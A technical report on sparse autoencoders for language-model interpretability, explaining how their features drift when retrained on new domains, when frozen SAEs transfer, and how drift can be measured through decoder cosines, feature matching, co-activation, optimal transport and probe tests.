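# Preventing feature drift when sparse autoencoders are adapted across domains

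## What are sparse autoencoders, and what does it mean for their features to drift?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activations of a larger network, most often a language model. It reconstructs each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Researchers use SAEs to interpret the larger network, because a single SAE unit, known as a feature, often responds to one concept, while a single neuron in a language model tends to respond to many unrelated ones. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give "Arabic text" and "citations in scientific papers" as examples of what features represented in early studies of a one-layer model. They concede that simpler tools often do better when the concept is known in advance, and argue that the value of SAEs is in finding concepts that nobody had thought to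 look for.

Feature drift is a change in what a feature detects or represents, caused by retraining the SAE. It matters because people label individual features, fit classifiers to them, and amplify them to push a model's output towards a concept. An SAE trained on web text (its source domain) may poorly reconstruct the model's activations on court filings or medical notes (a target domain). Further training on the new text can improve the reconstruction, but it can also leave the old labels and classifiers attached to features that now mean something else.

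### Architecture and loss

Let x be an activation vector of d numbers, read at one layer of the model for one token (a word or piece of a word). The encoder turns x into F feature activations, and the decoder turns those back into an approximation of x:

z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

W_enc has F rows, W_dec has F columns, b_enc and b_dec are constant offsets, and σ sets most entries of z to zero. Row i of W_enc and its offset in b_enc determine when feature i fires; *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes these rows as detectors. Column i of W_dec, the decoder direction, is the vector that the feature adds to the reconstruction for each unit of activation. The decoder directions together form the dictionary, which usually has far more directions than the activations have dimensions. The SAEs used in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*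 (Chopra, 2026) expand 1,152-dimensional activations into 16,384 to 262,144 features.

Training minimises a loss that Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, write in this general form, leaving aside an auxiliary term that some designs add to revive features that never fire:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(z)

The first term is the reconstruction error. S(z) penalises codes that use many features, and λ sets the trade-off between reconstruction accuracy and sparsity.

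SAE designs differ mainly in how they enforce that sparsity. An L1 penalty, the sum of the activations' absolute values, pushes small activations to zero. A TopK SAE instead keeps only the k largest encoder outputs for each input. BatchTopK keeps the n × k largest outputs across a batch of n inputs, so a complicated input can use more than k features and a simple one fewer. JumpReLU gives each feature its own learned threshold, zeroes any output below it, and penalises the number of features that remain.

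In the L1 version, designers hold each decoder direction to length one. Otherwise, as the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains, training could lower the penalty by shrinking every activation and lengthening every decoder direction to compensate, without making the activations any sparser.

### Measures of fit

Researchers usually judge an SAE by three numbers. Explained variance (EV) is the share of the activations' variance that the reconstruction captures:

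EV = 1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − x̄‖²)

where x̄ is the mean activation. L0 is the average number of features that fire on one input. The cross-entropy change is the rise in the language model's next-token loss when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activations partway through the model's computation. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) rescales this last quantity into "loss recovered", on which a perfect reconstruction scores 100% and a reconstruction of all zeros scores 0%. For a sense of scale, the SAE that Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) trained for *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting* had an EV of 0.719 on general educational web text, with an L0 of 50.

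These measures are averages over the whole dictionary, and good values do not guarantee that individual features mean anything. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared fully trained SAEs with versions whose encoder or decoder stayed frozen during training. The frozen versions explained less variance but matched the fully trained ones on cross-entropy loss. An adapted SAE can likewise score well on these measures after many of its features have changed.

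### A feature and the tools built on it

Suppose a legal-technology team uses an SAE trained on web text. Its feature 4,217 fires on "you may cancel your subscription at any time", on news of a football club ending a manager's contract, and on advice about notice periods. To label the feature, the team can follow the usual procedure, as Peng and colleagues describe it, and give a language model texts on which the feature fires strongly alongside texts on which it does not. The model then names the concept that the first group shares, which here is "contract termination". The team can also test whether the label predicts the feature's activity on new text.

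The team files the label under a feature number, which has meaning only within one SAE. *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?* (Zhang and Ashley, 2026) lists such numbers for 26 fact patterns in trade-secret disputes. For the pattern "the information could be learned by reverse-engineering", the best single feature was number 4,610 at layer 20 of Google's Gemma-2 2B, and number 790 at layer 9 of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. The study kept both the models and the SAEs fixed. If someone retrained one of those SAEs, the same layer and number would still identify a feature, but that feature might have a different meaning.

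Now the team retrains its SAE on court filings, starting from the existing weights (a warm start). Filings mention few subscriptions and many dismissed claims. If feature 4,217 ends up firing on rulings that end a lawsuit, and its decoder direction shifts to match, each tool fails in a different way.

The label no longer matches the feature because the encoder has changed. A search for "contract termination" returns text about dismissals, and an auditor who reads only the label can't tell that anything is wrong.

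A probe is a classifier that predicts a concept from activations. The simplest kind applies a cut-off to one feature, such as flagging a passage if z₄₂₁₇ exceeds 2.0. After the autoencoder is retrained, this probe flags dismissed claims and misses cancelled leases. A probe can fail even if the feature still represents the same concept, because the feature may now fire half as strongly on the same passages and fall below the cut-off that the team fitted to the old activations.

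Steering a language model with an SAE feature depends on the decoder. In the method from *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025), the encoder computes z, the researcher raises the chosen feature's activation by a multiple of the largest activation in z, and the decoder turns the result back into an activation vector. With the retrained SAE, raising feature 4,217 adds the direction for dismissed lawsuits, so the model writes about judges and motions instead of about ending an agreement. A team could avoid this problem by saving the old direction and adding it directly to the activations, as long as the language model itself had not changed.

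### Three causes of change

Retraining is only one reason why a feature may behave differently. Write h(t) for the activation that the language model computes from a piece of text t. Feature i then has the value

z_i = σ(row i of W_enc · h(t) + offset i)

and a change can enter through the text t, through the model that computes h, or through the SAE's own weights.

| What happens | Language model | SAE weights | Term |
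|---|---|---|---|
| New data, such as court filings in place of web text | Same | Same | Usage shift |
| Fine-tuning of the language model | Changed | Same | Usage shift |
| Retraining of the SAE | Same | Changed | Feature drift, if the feature's meaning changes |

New data alone can change a feature's activity a good deal. Before any retraining, feature 4,217 might fire on one token in 5,000 of web text and one in 200 of court filings, because filings discuss terminated agreements more often. Features can also respond differently to the same words in a different context. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measured this in 27 pretrained SAEs from several model families by rewriting prompts while leaving a target span of text unchanged. For each of the 1,000 prompts, changes to the context or to the wrapper around the prompt shifted the features' activity more, on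 average across the SAEs, than small local edits did.

Fine-tuning the model has a similar effect. Chopra fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B separately on four tasks and passed the activations through SAEs with frozen weights, so each feature kept the same encoder row and decoder direction. After training on a natural-language inference dataset, the raw activations at layer 22 still had a cosine similarity of 0.960 to the old ones, but the similarity of the feature activations had fallen to 0.557. A small change in the SAE's input can push many features across their activation thresholds, so feature activations are sensitive to changes in the model.

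Some papers nevertheless call this "feature drift". Ning, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Features*, define a feature's drift as the average absolute change in its activation between a reference model, normally the original one, and the model being trained, with the frozen SAE as the coordinate system. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) uses the phrase in the same sense for CLIP, a family of models that relate images to text. This report uses "usage shift" for such changes and "feature drift" only for changes that come from retraining the SAE. Penalties against usage shift apply when training the language model, while penalties against feature drift apply when training the SAE.

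A model and its SAE can both change at once. In *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained language models repeatedly on their own output. They evaluated each generation with both the original, frozen SAE and a copy fine-tuned on that generation's activations. In the fine-tuned case, both the model and the SAE have changed, so comparing a feature before and after mixes the two causes. Running the old and new SAEs on identical activations isolates the effect of fine-tuning the SAE.

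### What can change within a feature

A retrained feature can change in its decoder direction, its encoder, or its usage (how often and how strongly it fires on a given body of text). These changes don't always occur together.

Even before an SAE is retrained, a feature's effect on the model's output can't reliably be inferred from the text that activates it. Arad and colleagues describe a feature in a Gemma 2 model that activates on the word "primary"; when they amplified it heavily, the model repeated the word "school". They gave each feature one score for how well its decoder direction matched the tokens that activated it, and another for how much it promoted the expected tokens in the output. Few features scored high on both. A team that inspects only the text that activates a feature could therefore miss a change that makes the feature useless for steering.

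The reverse error is also possible, because every decoder direction could stay the same while the features fired on different inputs. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) prove in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* that for some dictionaries there is a second encoder that reconstructs the data just as accurately but activates different features on a share of the inputs. In a TopK SAE, the inputs that activate a feature can change even if its own encoder row doesn't. Feature 4,217 fires only if its output is among the k largest, so it can stop firing on passages where it used to fire if retraining strengthens several competing features.

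*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) tests SAEs on synthetic data with known true features, and reports separate scores for how closely the decoder directions match the true directions and whether the features fire at the right times. How often a feature fires is weaker evidence of drift than either its direction or when it fires. If feature 4,217 fires more often after retraining, its meaning may have changed, but its threshold may also have dropped, or the test set may just contain more terminated contracts.

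### Why the loss permits drift

The loss doesn't depend on how features are numbered. If features 4,217 and 9,003 swapped encoder rows, biases, decoder directions and any thresholds, the reconstruction and sparsity for every input would stay the same, and so would the loss, but both features' labels would be wrong. For this reason, theorists ask only that training recover a dictionary up to reordering and changes of scale or sign. A warm start, in which training begins from the old weights, makes a complete swap unlikely because the weights change in small steps. Only this gradual movement preserves the numbering, and the loss doesn't pull a feature back once it has begun to move.

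Meaning has somewhat more protection than numbering. Gupte and colleagues show the limits of what reconstruction can fix with a simplified, linear autoencoder whose decoder W has perpendicular columns of length one. Replace W by WQ, where Q is any rotation. Then

(WQ)(WQ)ᵀ = W Q Qᵀ Wᵀ = W Wᵀ

so the reconstruction does not change at all, while the feature values become Qᵀz. A classifier that reads all the features can undo the rotation and lose nothing. A classifier that reads one feature cannot, because the information it relied on may now lie across many. A real SAE has less freedom than this, since its sparsity penalty disfavours spreading. Rotating the code (1, 0) by 45 degrees gives two entries of size 0.71, which raises the L1 penalty from 1 to 1.41.

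Even so, many different sets of features satisfy the loss about equally well. Barez and colleagues report that when researchers train the same SAE on the same data from different random starting points, often fewer than half of the features recur, and that frequent and semantically clear features are the most stable. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that the unstable features contribute little individually and reflect low-dimensional structure that recurs from run to run but is divided into features differently each time. These experiments began from random weights, so they probably overstate how much features would change from a warm start.

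Retraining on a new domain loosens the constraint further, because the loss is averaged over the training data. If that data consists of court filings, the loss is the same whether or not feature 4,217 still fires on the phrase "cancel your subscription". The loss would depend on this only if training included source-domain text or an added penalty.

The sparsity term can also favour a change in a feature's meaning. Barez and colleagues describe feature absorption, in which a specific feature takes over part of a general feature's direction, and the general feature stops firing where it should. For example, a feature for words starting with S does not fire on "short" because a feature for that word fires instead. Court filings constantly use the phrase "termination for cause". A single feature that represents both termination and its ground incurs a smaller sparsity penalty than two features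 firing together, so training could produce one and stop feature 4,217 from firing on those passages. Feature 4,217's label, "contract termination", would still look right on every passage where it fired, but a lawyer relying on it would miss the dismissals for misconduct.

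## Does an autoencoder need retraining for a new domain?

An SAE's features can't drift if nobody retrains it, so a team should first check whether the frozen SAE is good enough for the new material, as it often is. Frozen SAEs work well when developers turn a base model, which only continues text, into a chat model. They work less well on text and images far from their training data.

### From base models to chat models

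In 2024 several groups found that an SAE trained on a base model usually also works on the chat version of that model. This mattered because developers fine-tune the same model many times, and training new SAEs for each version takes a lot of compute.

Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, released SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. They also trained a few SAEs on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B and compared them with the base-model SAEs on activations from 1,024 responses written by the chat model. The base-model SAEs raised the cross-entropy loss only slightly more than the chat-model SAEs did. For the smaller Gemma 2 2B, *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) reports that the same SAE, on the same web text, raised the loss by 0.863 in the base model and 0.886 in the chat model.

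In *Llama Scope* (2024), an SAE for Llama 3.1 8B increased the base model's loss by 0.162 and the chat model's by only 0.090. The paper's explanation is that predictions on chat tasks are less affected by the SAE's errors, so the smaller increase doesn't mean that the SAE suited the chat model better.

*DLM-Scope* (2026) found the same pattern in Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, which fills in masked tokens over several passes instead of writing from left to right. At five layers between 1 and 23, SAEs trained on the base and chat versions performed almost identically in the chat model. At layer 27, the deepest, the base SAE raised the loss much more than the chat SAE did. Researchers still transfer SAEs in practice. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026), for example, applies Gemma Scope's base-model SAEs directly to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B.

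Cross-entropy loss can understate what an SAE misses, however. The base SAEs in *Gemma Scope* looked weaker on unexplained variance (1 − EV) than on loss. Lieberum and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning mostly re-weights old features and adds a few chat-specific ones that have little effect on the next token. If so, an SAE that lacked the new features would lose some EV while the loss hardly changed. A researcher studying chat behaviour may need those features.

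### Old features in new combinations

In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) tested the re-weighting idea on six pairs of base and chat models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. They trained TopK SAEs with 65,536 features, 100 of them active per token, at three depths of each base model. They then kept the SAEs frozen and changed the data and the model one at a time, so what they call "feature drift" is usage shift.

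Moving a frozen SAE from pretraining text to chat logs raised unexplained variance by about 5%, and switching to the chat model added another 2–3%. The new text therefore increased the error more than the new model did, which is a concern for domain adaptation because the text is usually what changes. The frozen SAEs were about 9% worse than SAEs trained on the chat models themselves. This may understate the gap, because the chat SAEs had only a quarter as much training data. Qwen2.5 showed hardly any loss, which the researchers attribute to the large amount of conversation in its pretraining data.

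One explanation for such good transfer is that base and chat models produce nearly identical activations. To test it, Galichin and colleagues ran both models on the same text and kept only the tokens whose two activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9. These made up 13–17% of tokens, depending on the layer. They then computed two ratios:

Explained ratio = (average of ‖x_chat − x̂_chat‖²) / (average of ‖x_chat − x_base‖²)

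Intersection ratio = (features active in both models) / (features active in either)

The explained ratio was between 0.3 and 0.7, so the SAE's reconstruction was closer to the chat activation than the base activation was. The intersection ratio was between 0.1 and 0.5, which means the two models shared about 18 to 67 of their 100 active features per token. The researchers conclude that chat training mostly recombines existing features. In a further experiment on Gemma 2 2B, they used base-SAE features that fired on harmful requests in the chat model to control whether that model refused.

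The explained ratio is easier to satisfy than it looks. If two activations have equal length and a cosine of 0.9, the squared distance between them is 2(1 − 0.9) = 0.2 of their squared length, so a ratio of 0.7 leaves 14% of that squared length unexplained. At a cosine of 0.5, the same ratio leaves 70% unexplained. Good reconstruction also doesn't prove that the features are the right ones. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, by the same six researchers, SAEs whose decoder directions had to stay close to random starting values still reached an EV of 0.79, compared with 0.85 for ordinary SAEs. The refusal experiment is better evidence that the old features mean something in the chat model, but it covers only one behaviour in one model.

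### Similar activations, different codes

Chopra's finding that fine-tuning changed the SAE's codes far more than Gemma 3 1B's raw activations can look like evidence against transfer. The starting point was already an instruction-tuned model, and each fine-tuning run used at most 2,000 examples of a single task. The codes changed more at greater depth:

| Fine-tuning task | Raw cosine, layer 7 | SAE cosine, layer 7 | Raw cosine, layer 22 | SAE cosine, layer 22 |
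|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural-language inference | 0.996 | 0.874 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| Grade-school mathematics | 0.996 | 0.894 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.998 | 0.898 | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Tool calling (50 examples) | 0.999 | 0.949 | 0.976 | 0.873 |

These results agree with the low intersection ratios that Galichin and colleagues found. In both studies, fine-tuning changed which features fired. Chopra did not report reconstruction error, so the study does not show whether the old dictionary could still describe the new activations.

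The raw cosines also make the change in the model look smaller than it was. If two vectors of equal length have a cosine of 0.960, their difference is 28% as long as either one, since √(2 × 0.04) ≈ 0.28. Any component that all activations share raises the raw cosine further, but the SAE subtracts a constant offset before encoding.

The changes also affected features unrelated to the task. Chopra shifted the original activations along the main directions in which fine-tuning had moved them and recorded which features switched on or off most often. After training on natural-language inference, which involves no programming, four of the ten most affected features at layer 22 concerned code. Ten features is a small sample, but a team that fine-tunes its model should also recheck labels that aren't closely related to the task.

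### Changes that the old dictionary misses

Many developers fine-tune with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model's weights and adds a product of two much smaller matrices to some of them. Prasanth K (2026), in *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters*, trained four LoRA adapters of different sizes for Gemma 2 9B on 10,000 instruction-following examples. The study then looked only at what each adapter changed:

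h_Δ = h_adapted − h_base

It passed h_Δ through Gemma Scope's frozen SAEs and divided the length of the reconstruction error by the length of h_Δ. The frozen SAEs scored between 1.13 and 2.46 across six layers, which is worse than the score of 1 that an SAE would get by returning only zeros. New SAEs trained on the differences scored between 0.34 and 0.65 on unseen examples.

Those new SAEs found structure in the differences, but the failure of the old ones is harder to interpret. Gemma Scope's SAEs learned to reconstruct whole activations, so their thresholds and offsets suit those inputs. Because an SAE is nonlinear, its output for h_Δ alone doesn't determine how well it would reconstruct h_adapted. The decoder's constant offset may explain part of the error. It is added to every reconstruction, even when no feature fires, and it distorts the result most when h_Δ is short. The error was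 indeed highest at layer 5, where the differences were shortest.

Prasanth K also compared the decoder directions of the new SAEs with those of Gemma Scope. On average, a new direction had a cosine of 0.071 with its closest match among the 16,384 old ones. The best match among 16,384 random directions in 3,584 dimensions would also have a cosine of about 0.07. The paper puts the chance value at about zero, which is correct only for a single pair. The new features therefore matched the old ones about as well as random vectors would. Either the adapters use new directions, or many of the new features barely moved from their random starting values. The paper acknowledges that it lacks a comparison between two SAEs trained separately on the base model. It also used a single random seed, and the adapted models gave the same outputs as the base model on test prompts.

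In *From Behavior to Geometry*, Wang, He and Ling give separate evidence that LoRA can create new directions. They fine-tuned a model to distinguish senses of a word and found new directions in its middle layers that separated the senses at the token positions that mattered for the task. They studied the activations themselves, so an existing SAE might still be able to represent such a direction by combining several of its features.

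### New text and new images

If only the data changes, an SAE's performance depends largely on its training data. Lieberum and colleagues tested Gemma Scope on subsets of the Pile, a large mixed text collection. The SAEs did best on formulaic mathematics problems and worst on Europarl, a multilingual collection of European Parliament proceedings, probably because most of their training text was in English. Koriagin and colleagues also found that a pretrained SAE missed features needed for chemistry, Russian and UN debates.

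*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) found that SAEs trained only on medical text reconstructed it better than broad-domain SAEs did, and that their features matched clinical concepts more closely. A broad-domain SAE may still have coarser versions of the same concepts, though, because it has to divide its dictionary among many fields.

Bouchacourt and Brison (2026), in *Explanations that Transfer*, trained SAEs on one collection of medical questions and articles and then applied them, frozen, to five others. The feature descriptions carried over to the new collections. This is direct evidence that features can keep their meanings when the data changes, but every collection was medical. The SAEs also had an extra training objective that pulled the codes of questions towards those of relevant documents, so a plain SAE might not transfer as well.

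Lim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Selective Remapping of Visual Concepts During Adaptation*, trained an SAE on CLIP's activations for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. On other image collections, each feature picked out the same concept if it was present, and otherwise fired weakly or on images with no clear theme. They also adapted CLIP to new classification tasks by adding trainable tokens to its input without changing its weights. Most of the improvement came from linking existing concepts to the new classes.

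*Sparse Autoencoders for LoRA-Adapted CLIP Under Domain Shift* reports a less favourable result. It compares three combinations: the original CLIP with a general SAE, a LoRA-adapted CLIP with the same SAE, and the adapted CLIP with an SAE trained for the new domain. The general SAE became less reliable as the images became less like ImageNet. Reconstruction error, sparsity and the features' ability to distinguish classes all worsened, as did CLIP's accuracy when it ran on the reconstructions. Retraining the SAE reversed much of this decline. According to the paper, features should not be judged only by the images that activate them most strongly, because a feature can look specific on those images while firing on many others.

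### Why the results seem to conflict

The studies changed different things and measured different quantities:

| Study | What changed | Measure | Result for the frozen SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lieberum and colleagues | Chat training | Cross-entropy change | Almost as good as an SAE trained on the chat model |
| Galichin and colleagues | Chat training and chat text | Unexplained variance | 7–8% worse |
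| Chopra | Fine-tuning on one task | Cosine between old and new codes | As low as 0.557 |
| Prasanth K | LoRA | Relative error on the change alone | 1.13 to 2.46 |
| *Sparse Autoencoders for LoRA-Adapted CLIP Under Domain Shift* | LoRA and image domain | Several, including accuracy and reconstruction error | Worse further from ImageNet |

A single SAE could produce several of these results at once. Suppose fine-tuning adds a vector δ to each activation, a tenth as long as the activation itself, in a direction that the dictionary lacks. If the SAE misses δ completely and reconstructs the rest as before, the squared error grows by only 0.1² = 1% of the activation's squared length. EV hardly changes, and the cross-entropy loss may not either, even though the SAE captures none of δ. If δ instead lies along directions the dictionary already has, reconstruction stays good, but the codes can change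 a lot as features cross their thresholds.

The size of the shift also matters. For a linear autoencoder with fixed weights, the expected error depends only on the second moments of the activations, so the autoencoder will reconstruct a domain worse if it puts more variance in poorly covered directions. Chat training seems to be a mild shift for most of the models in these studies, and even milder for Qwen2.5. Moving from ImageNet photographs to very different images is a larger shift. The method of adaptation may also matter, since Lim and colleagues left CLIP's weights unchanged, while LoRA changes how the model computes its activations.

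### When to leave the SAE alone

A team may be able to keep the old dictionary if only feature usage has shifted. For example, feature 4,217 might still fire on terminated contracts in court filings, but half as strongly as on web text. The team then only needs to fit a new cut-off for its probe, and can keep the feature's label, its decoder direction and every other feature. Retraining could change all of these.

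If the dictionary lacks a direction, changing the cut-off won't help. Suppose the team wants to find dismissals "with prejudice", which stop a claimant from suing again on the same claim. It can train one classifier on the model's raw activations and another on the SAE's features. If the first finds these dismissals in new filings and the second doesn't, the model represents the distinction but the SAE has lost it, and some form of adaptation is necessary. EV could still be high in that case, as the example of δ shows, so the team needs to test the concepts it cares about as well as the average fit. It also needs a way to tell whether feature 4,217 has kept its meaning after the adaptation.

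## How can feature drift be measured?

After a warm start, each feature in the retrained SAE keeps its old index, so the easiest check is to compare its new decoder direction with its old one. If d_i and d′_i are the old and new directions of feature i, both scaled to length one, their cosine similarity is the dot product d_i · d′_i. It is 1 if the direction hasn't moved and near 0 if the two are unrelated. The calculation takes seconds and doesn't require running any text through the model.

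This comparison covers only the decoder, so it doesn't show when the feature fires. If the cosine is low, the SAE may have lost the concept, or another feature may now represent it, in which case the team could move the label to that feature. To find out which happened, the team has to compare each old feature with all the new ones.

### Matching features between dictionaries

The simplest search takes each old feature's best match, the largest value of d_i · d′_j over all new features j. Researchers often average these values over the dictionary. The weakness of this method is that several old features can claim the same new one. Suppose a small dictionary has old features a, b and c and new features x, y and z, with these cosines:

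| | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.95 | 0.10 | about 0 |
| b | 0.90 | 0.60 | about 0 |
| c | about 0 | about 0 | 0.99 |

Both a and b have x as their best match, and x can't keep both labels. The best-match scores of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.99 still average about 0.95, which makes the dictionary look almost unchanged.

One-to-one matching pairs each new feature with at most one old feature. The best pairing π maximises the sum of d_i · d′_π(i), and the Hungarian algorithm finds it without trying every possibility. Here, pairing a with x and b with y gives 0.95 + 0.60 = 1.55, while pairing a with y and b with x gives 0.10 + 0.90 = 1.00. The first sum is higher, so the mean falls to (0.95 + 0.60 + 0.99) / 3, or about 0.85. With a cut-off of 0.7, all three old features count as preserved under best-match comparison, but only two do under one-to-one matching.

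If directions a and b are both this close to x, the cosine between them must be at least 0.72. Such collisions are therefore mainly a risk for features that were already similar, like "contract termination" and "contract expiry".

In practice the two methods mostly agree. Gerasimov and colleagues found that 97.8% of the features matched by either method were matched by both. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, also found little difference. However, both studies compared SAEs trained from different random seeds, and retraining on a narrow domain might merge more features.

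Paulo and Belrose run the Hungarian algorithm a second time, on the encoder rows, and count a feature as shared only if both runs pair it with the same feature and both cosines are at least 0.7. The cut-off matters a great deal. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on different amounts of data. When they matched a BatchTopK SAE trained on 5 million tokens of Gemma 2 2B's activations to one trained on 500 million, the two runs agreed for 66.6% of features, but only 2.2% also passed the cut-off. In a pair of ReLU SAEs from the same study, feature 2,782 in one SAE was matched with feature 2,782 in the other, but one fired on the word "average" and the other on mathematical formatting.

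### Comparing when features fire

A more direct test of the encoder runs the old and new SAEs on the same activations and checks whether a feature fires on the same tokens. If z_i and z′_j are the two features' activations, their co-activation is

ρ(i, j) = E[z_i z′_j] / √(E[z_i²] E[z′_j²])

where E is the average over tokens. The value is 0 if the features never fire together and 1 if their activations are always proportional. Pearson correlation is similar but subtracts each feature's mean first. Neither detects a uniform change in strength, so the team must check the size of the activations separately.

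Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* that two features from different SAEs can have a co-activation of 1 and a decoder cosine of 0, or the reverse, even if both SAEs reconstruct every activation exactly. For example, two features could share a decoder direction while one fires only on leases and the other only on employment contracts.

Real SAEs show a milder version of this gap. Nelson and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with 4,096 features on Pythia-160M, a small language model, using different seeds. After one-to-one matching, the mean decoder cosine was 0.813, but the intersection ratio, measured between two SAEs instead of two models, averaged only 0.398. At that ratio, two SAEs share about 23 of their 40 active features per token.

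In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) report much closer agreement. Their matched features had a median activation correlation of 0.90, while the second-best matches had at most 0.03. They included only features with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7 in every other seed, whereas Nelson and colleagues included the whole dictionary. A high decoder cosine is therefore good evidence that an individual feature still fires on the same tokens, but a high average cosine across the dictionary is much weaker evidence about its codes.

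The choice of text also affects the result. Feature 4,217 might fire on the same passages of web text as before but on different passages of court filings. The team should measure co-activation separately on each domain, using enough text from each for rare features to fire.

### Splits and mergers

One-to-one matching can't represent a feature that has split in two or merged with another. Suvorikova and colleagues handle these cases with optimal transport, which finds the plan for moving masses from one arrangement to another that minimizes the total mismatch. They give each feature a mass equal to its activation energy, E[z_i²], divided by the SAE's total. The plan divides each old feature's mass among the new features so that each new feature receives exactly its own mass. Each unit of mass moved from old feature i to new feature j adds 2(1 − ρ(i, j)) to the total mismatch, or 2(1 − cosine)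 if the comparison uses decoder directions. The method also adds a small entropy penalty, which spreads the plan out slightly and makes it easier to compute.

Suppose a and b in the earlier example each have 30% of the energy and c has 40%. If x, y and z have the same shares, the optimal plan using decoder cosines, without the entropy penalty, is the Hungarian pairing, with a transport distance of 0.278. If retraining instead leaves x with 60% and y with almost nothing, the plan shows the merger by sending both a and b to x, but the transport distance falls to 0.098 because b is closer to x than to y. A team that looked only at the transport distance would conclude that the merger was the smaller change.

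In one pair of SAEs trained on a tiny story-writing model, the transport plan sent 98.75% of one feature's mass to a single feature in the other SAE. That mass made up only 54.76% of what the second feature received, and the rest came from other features. Both features fired most strongly on "mom", "dad" and "my", so comparing their labels would not have revealed this difference.

Energy weighting gives little weight to low-energy features, which is a drawback for anyone interested in rare concepts. Even so, in larger models the features that together held 10% of the energy accounted for 28–40% of the transport cost. Drift in rare features is therefore worth reporting separately.

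*Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (Cao, Do and Thai, 2026) applies optimal transport to individual features instead of whole dictionaries. The method represents each feature as a distribution over the hidden states on which it fires, weighted by its activation, and measures the distance between these distributions. It was designed to compare features from different layers.

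### Testing labels and probes

Functional tests, such as sparse probing, check whether the tools built on a feature still work, which geometric measures don't show. In sparse probing, a researcher selects the few features that best predict a known concept and trains a classifier on them. Gupte and colleagues use the top one, two or five features and compare the result with a classifier that uses all the SAE's features. If only the small classifiers get worse, the information has spread over more features, which is consistent with their rotation argument. They found this pattern after fine-tuning SAEs for Pythia-160M, even though reconstruction had largely recovered.

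Standard sparse probing selects the best features again for each SAE, so it can miss drift. If "contract termination" moves from feature 4,217 to feature 9,003, the new probe will use feature 9,003 and score as well as before. Ghosh and colleagues found that single-feature probes worked about as well in SAEs trained on 5 million tokens as in those trained on 500 million, although very few BatchTopK features passed the strict matching test. To test for drift, the team should run its old probe with the same feature numbers and cut-off as before.

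Drift can also be measured by testing whether a feature's old label still fits. In detection scoring, a language model uses a feature's label to predict which passages activate the feature. Paulo and Belrose used 100 activating passages and 100 others for each feature. A team can score the old label against both the old feature and the new one, and a large drop means the label no longer fits. Writing a new label would hide the change, because the new meaning may be just as easy to describe. Gerasimov and colleagues found high detection scores even for SAEs trained on a language model with random weights, although those SAEs' features rarely recurred from seed to seed.

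Steering depends on how a feature affects the model's output. Suvorikova and colleagues define the causal similarity of two features by removing each one's contribution from the activation separately and comparing the resulting changes in the model's output across many inputs. This comes closest to testing whether a feature still has the same effect after adaptation, but it requires extra runs of the language model for every feature.

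### Comprehensiveness and normalized AOPC

Two other measures test whether the features that an SAE identifies as important affect the model's prediction. Both come from research on explaining predictions by their inputs, such as the words in a review. Comprehensiveness is the average drop in the model's output as inputs are removed from most to least important. Such an average is called the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC).

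*Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) shows that raw AOPC scores aren't comparable between models. It compares two linear models, each with four inputs and an output of 1.0. With the inputs ranked perfectly by importance, the model that spreads its weight over the inputs (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1) scores 0.75, while the one that relies mostly on one input (0.7, 0.2, 0.1, 0) scores 0.90. The paper proposes rescaling each score between the lowest and highest values that any ordering of the inputs could produce for that model.

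Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, use a different normalisation for SAE features. Let ℓ_full be the model's raw score (logit) for the target token when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation. Let ℓ_none be that score with every feature set to zero, and ℓ_m the score with only the top m features set to zero. Then

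normalized comprehensiveness = (ℓ_full − ℓ_32) / |ℓ_full − ℓ_none|

normalized AOPC = average of (ℓ_full − ℓ_m) / |ℓ_full − ℓ_none| for m = 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64, 128

They calculate both measures at the last token of each prompt and exclude prompts where the denominator is below 0.1. If the full reconstruction gives a score of 10, an empty one gives 6, and removing the top 32 features gives 7, normalized comprehensiveness is (10 − 7)/(10 − 6) = 0.75. If removing those features lowers the score to 5, the result is 1.25, because the remaining features give a lower score than the empty reconstruction. Values above 1 are common in their results, so neither measure is a percentage.

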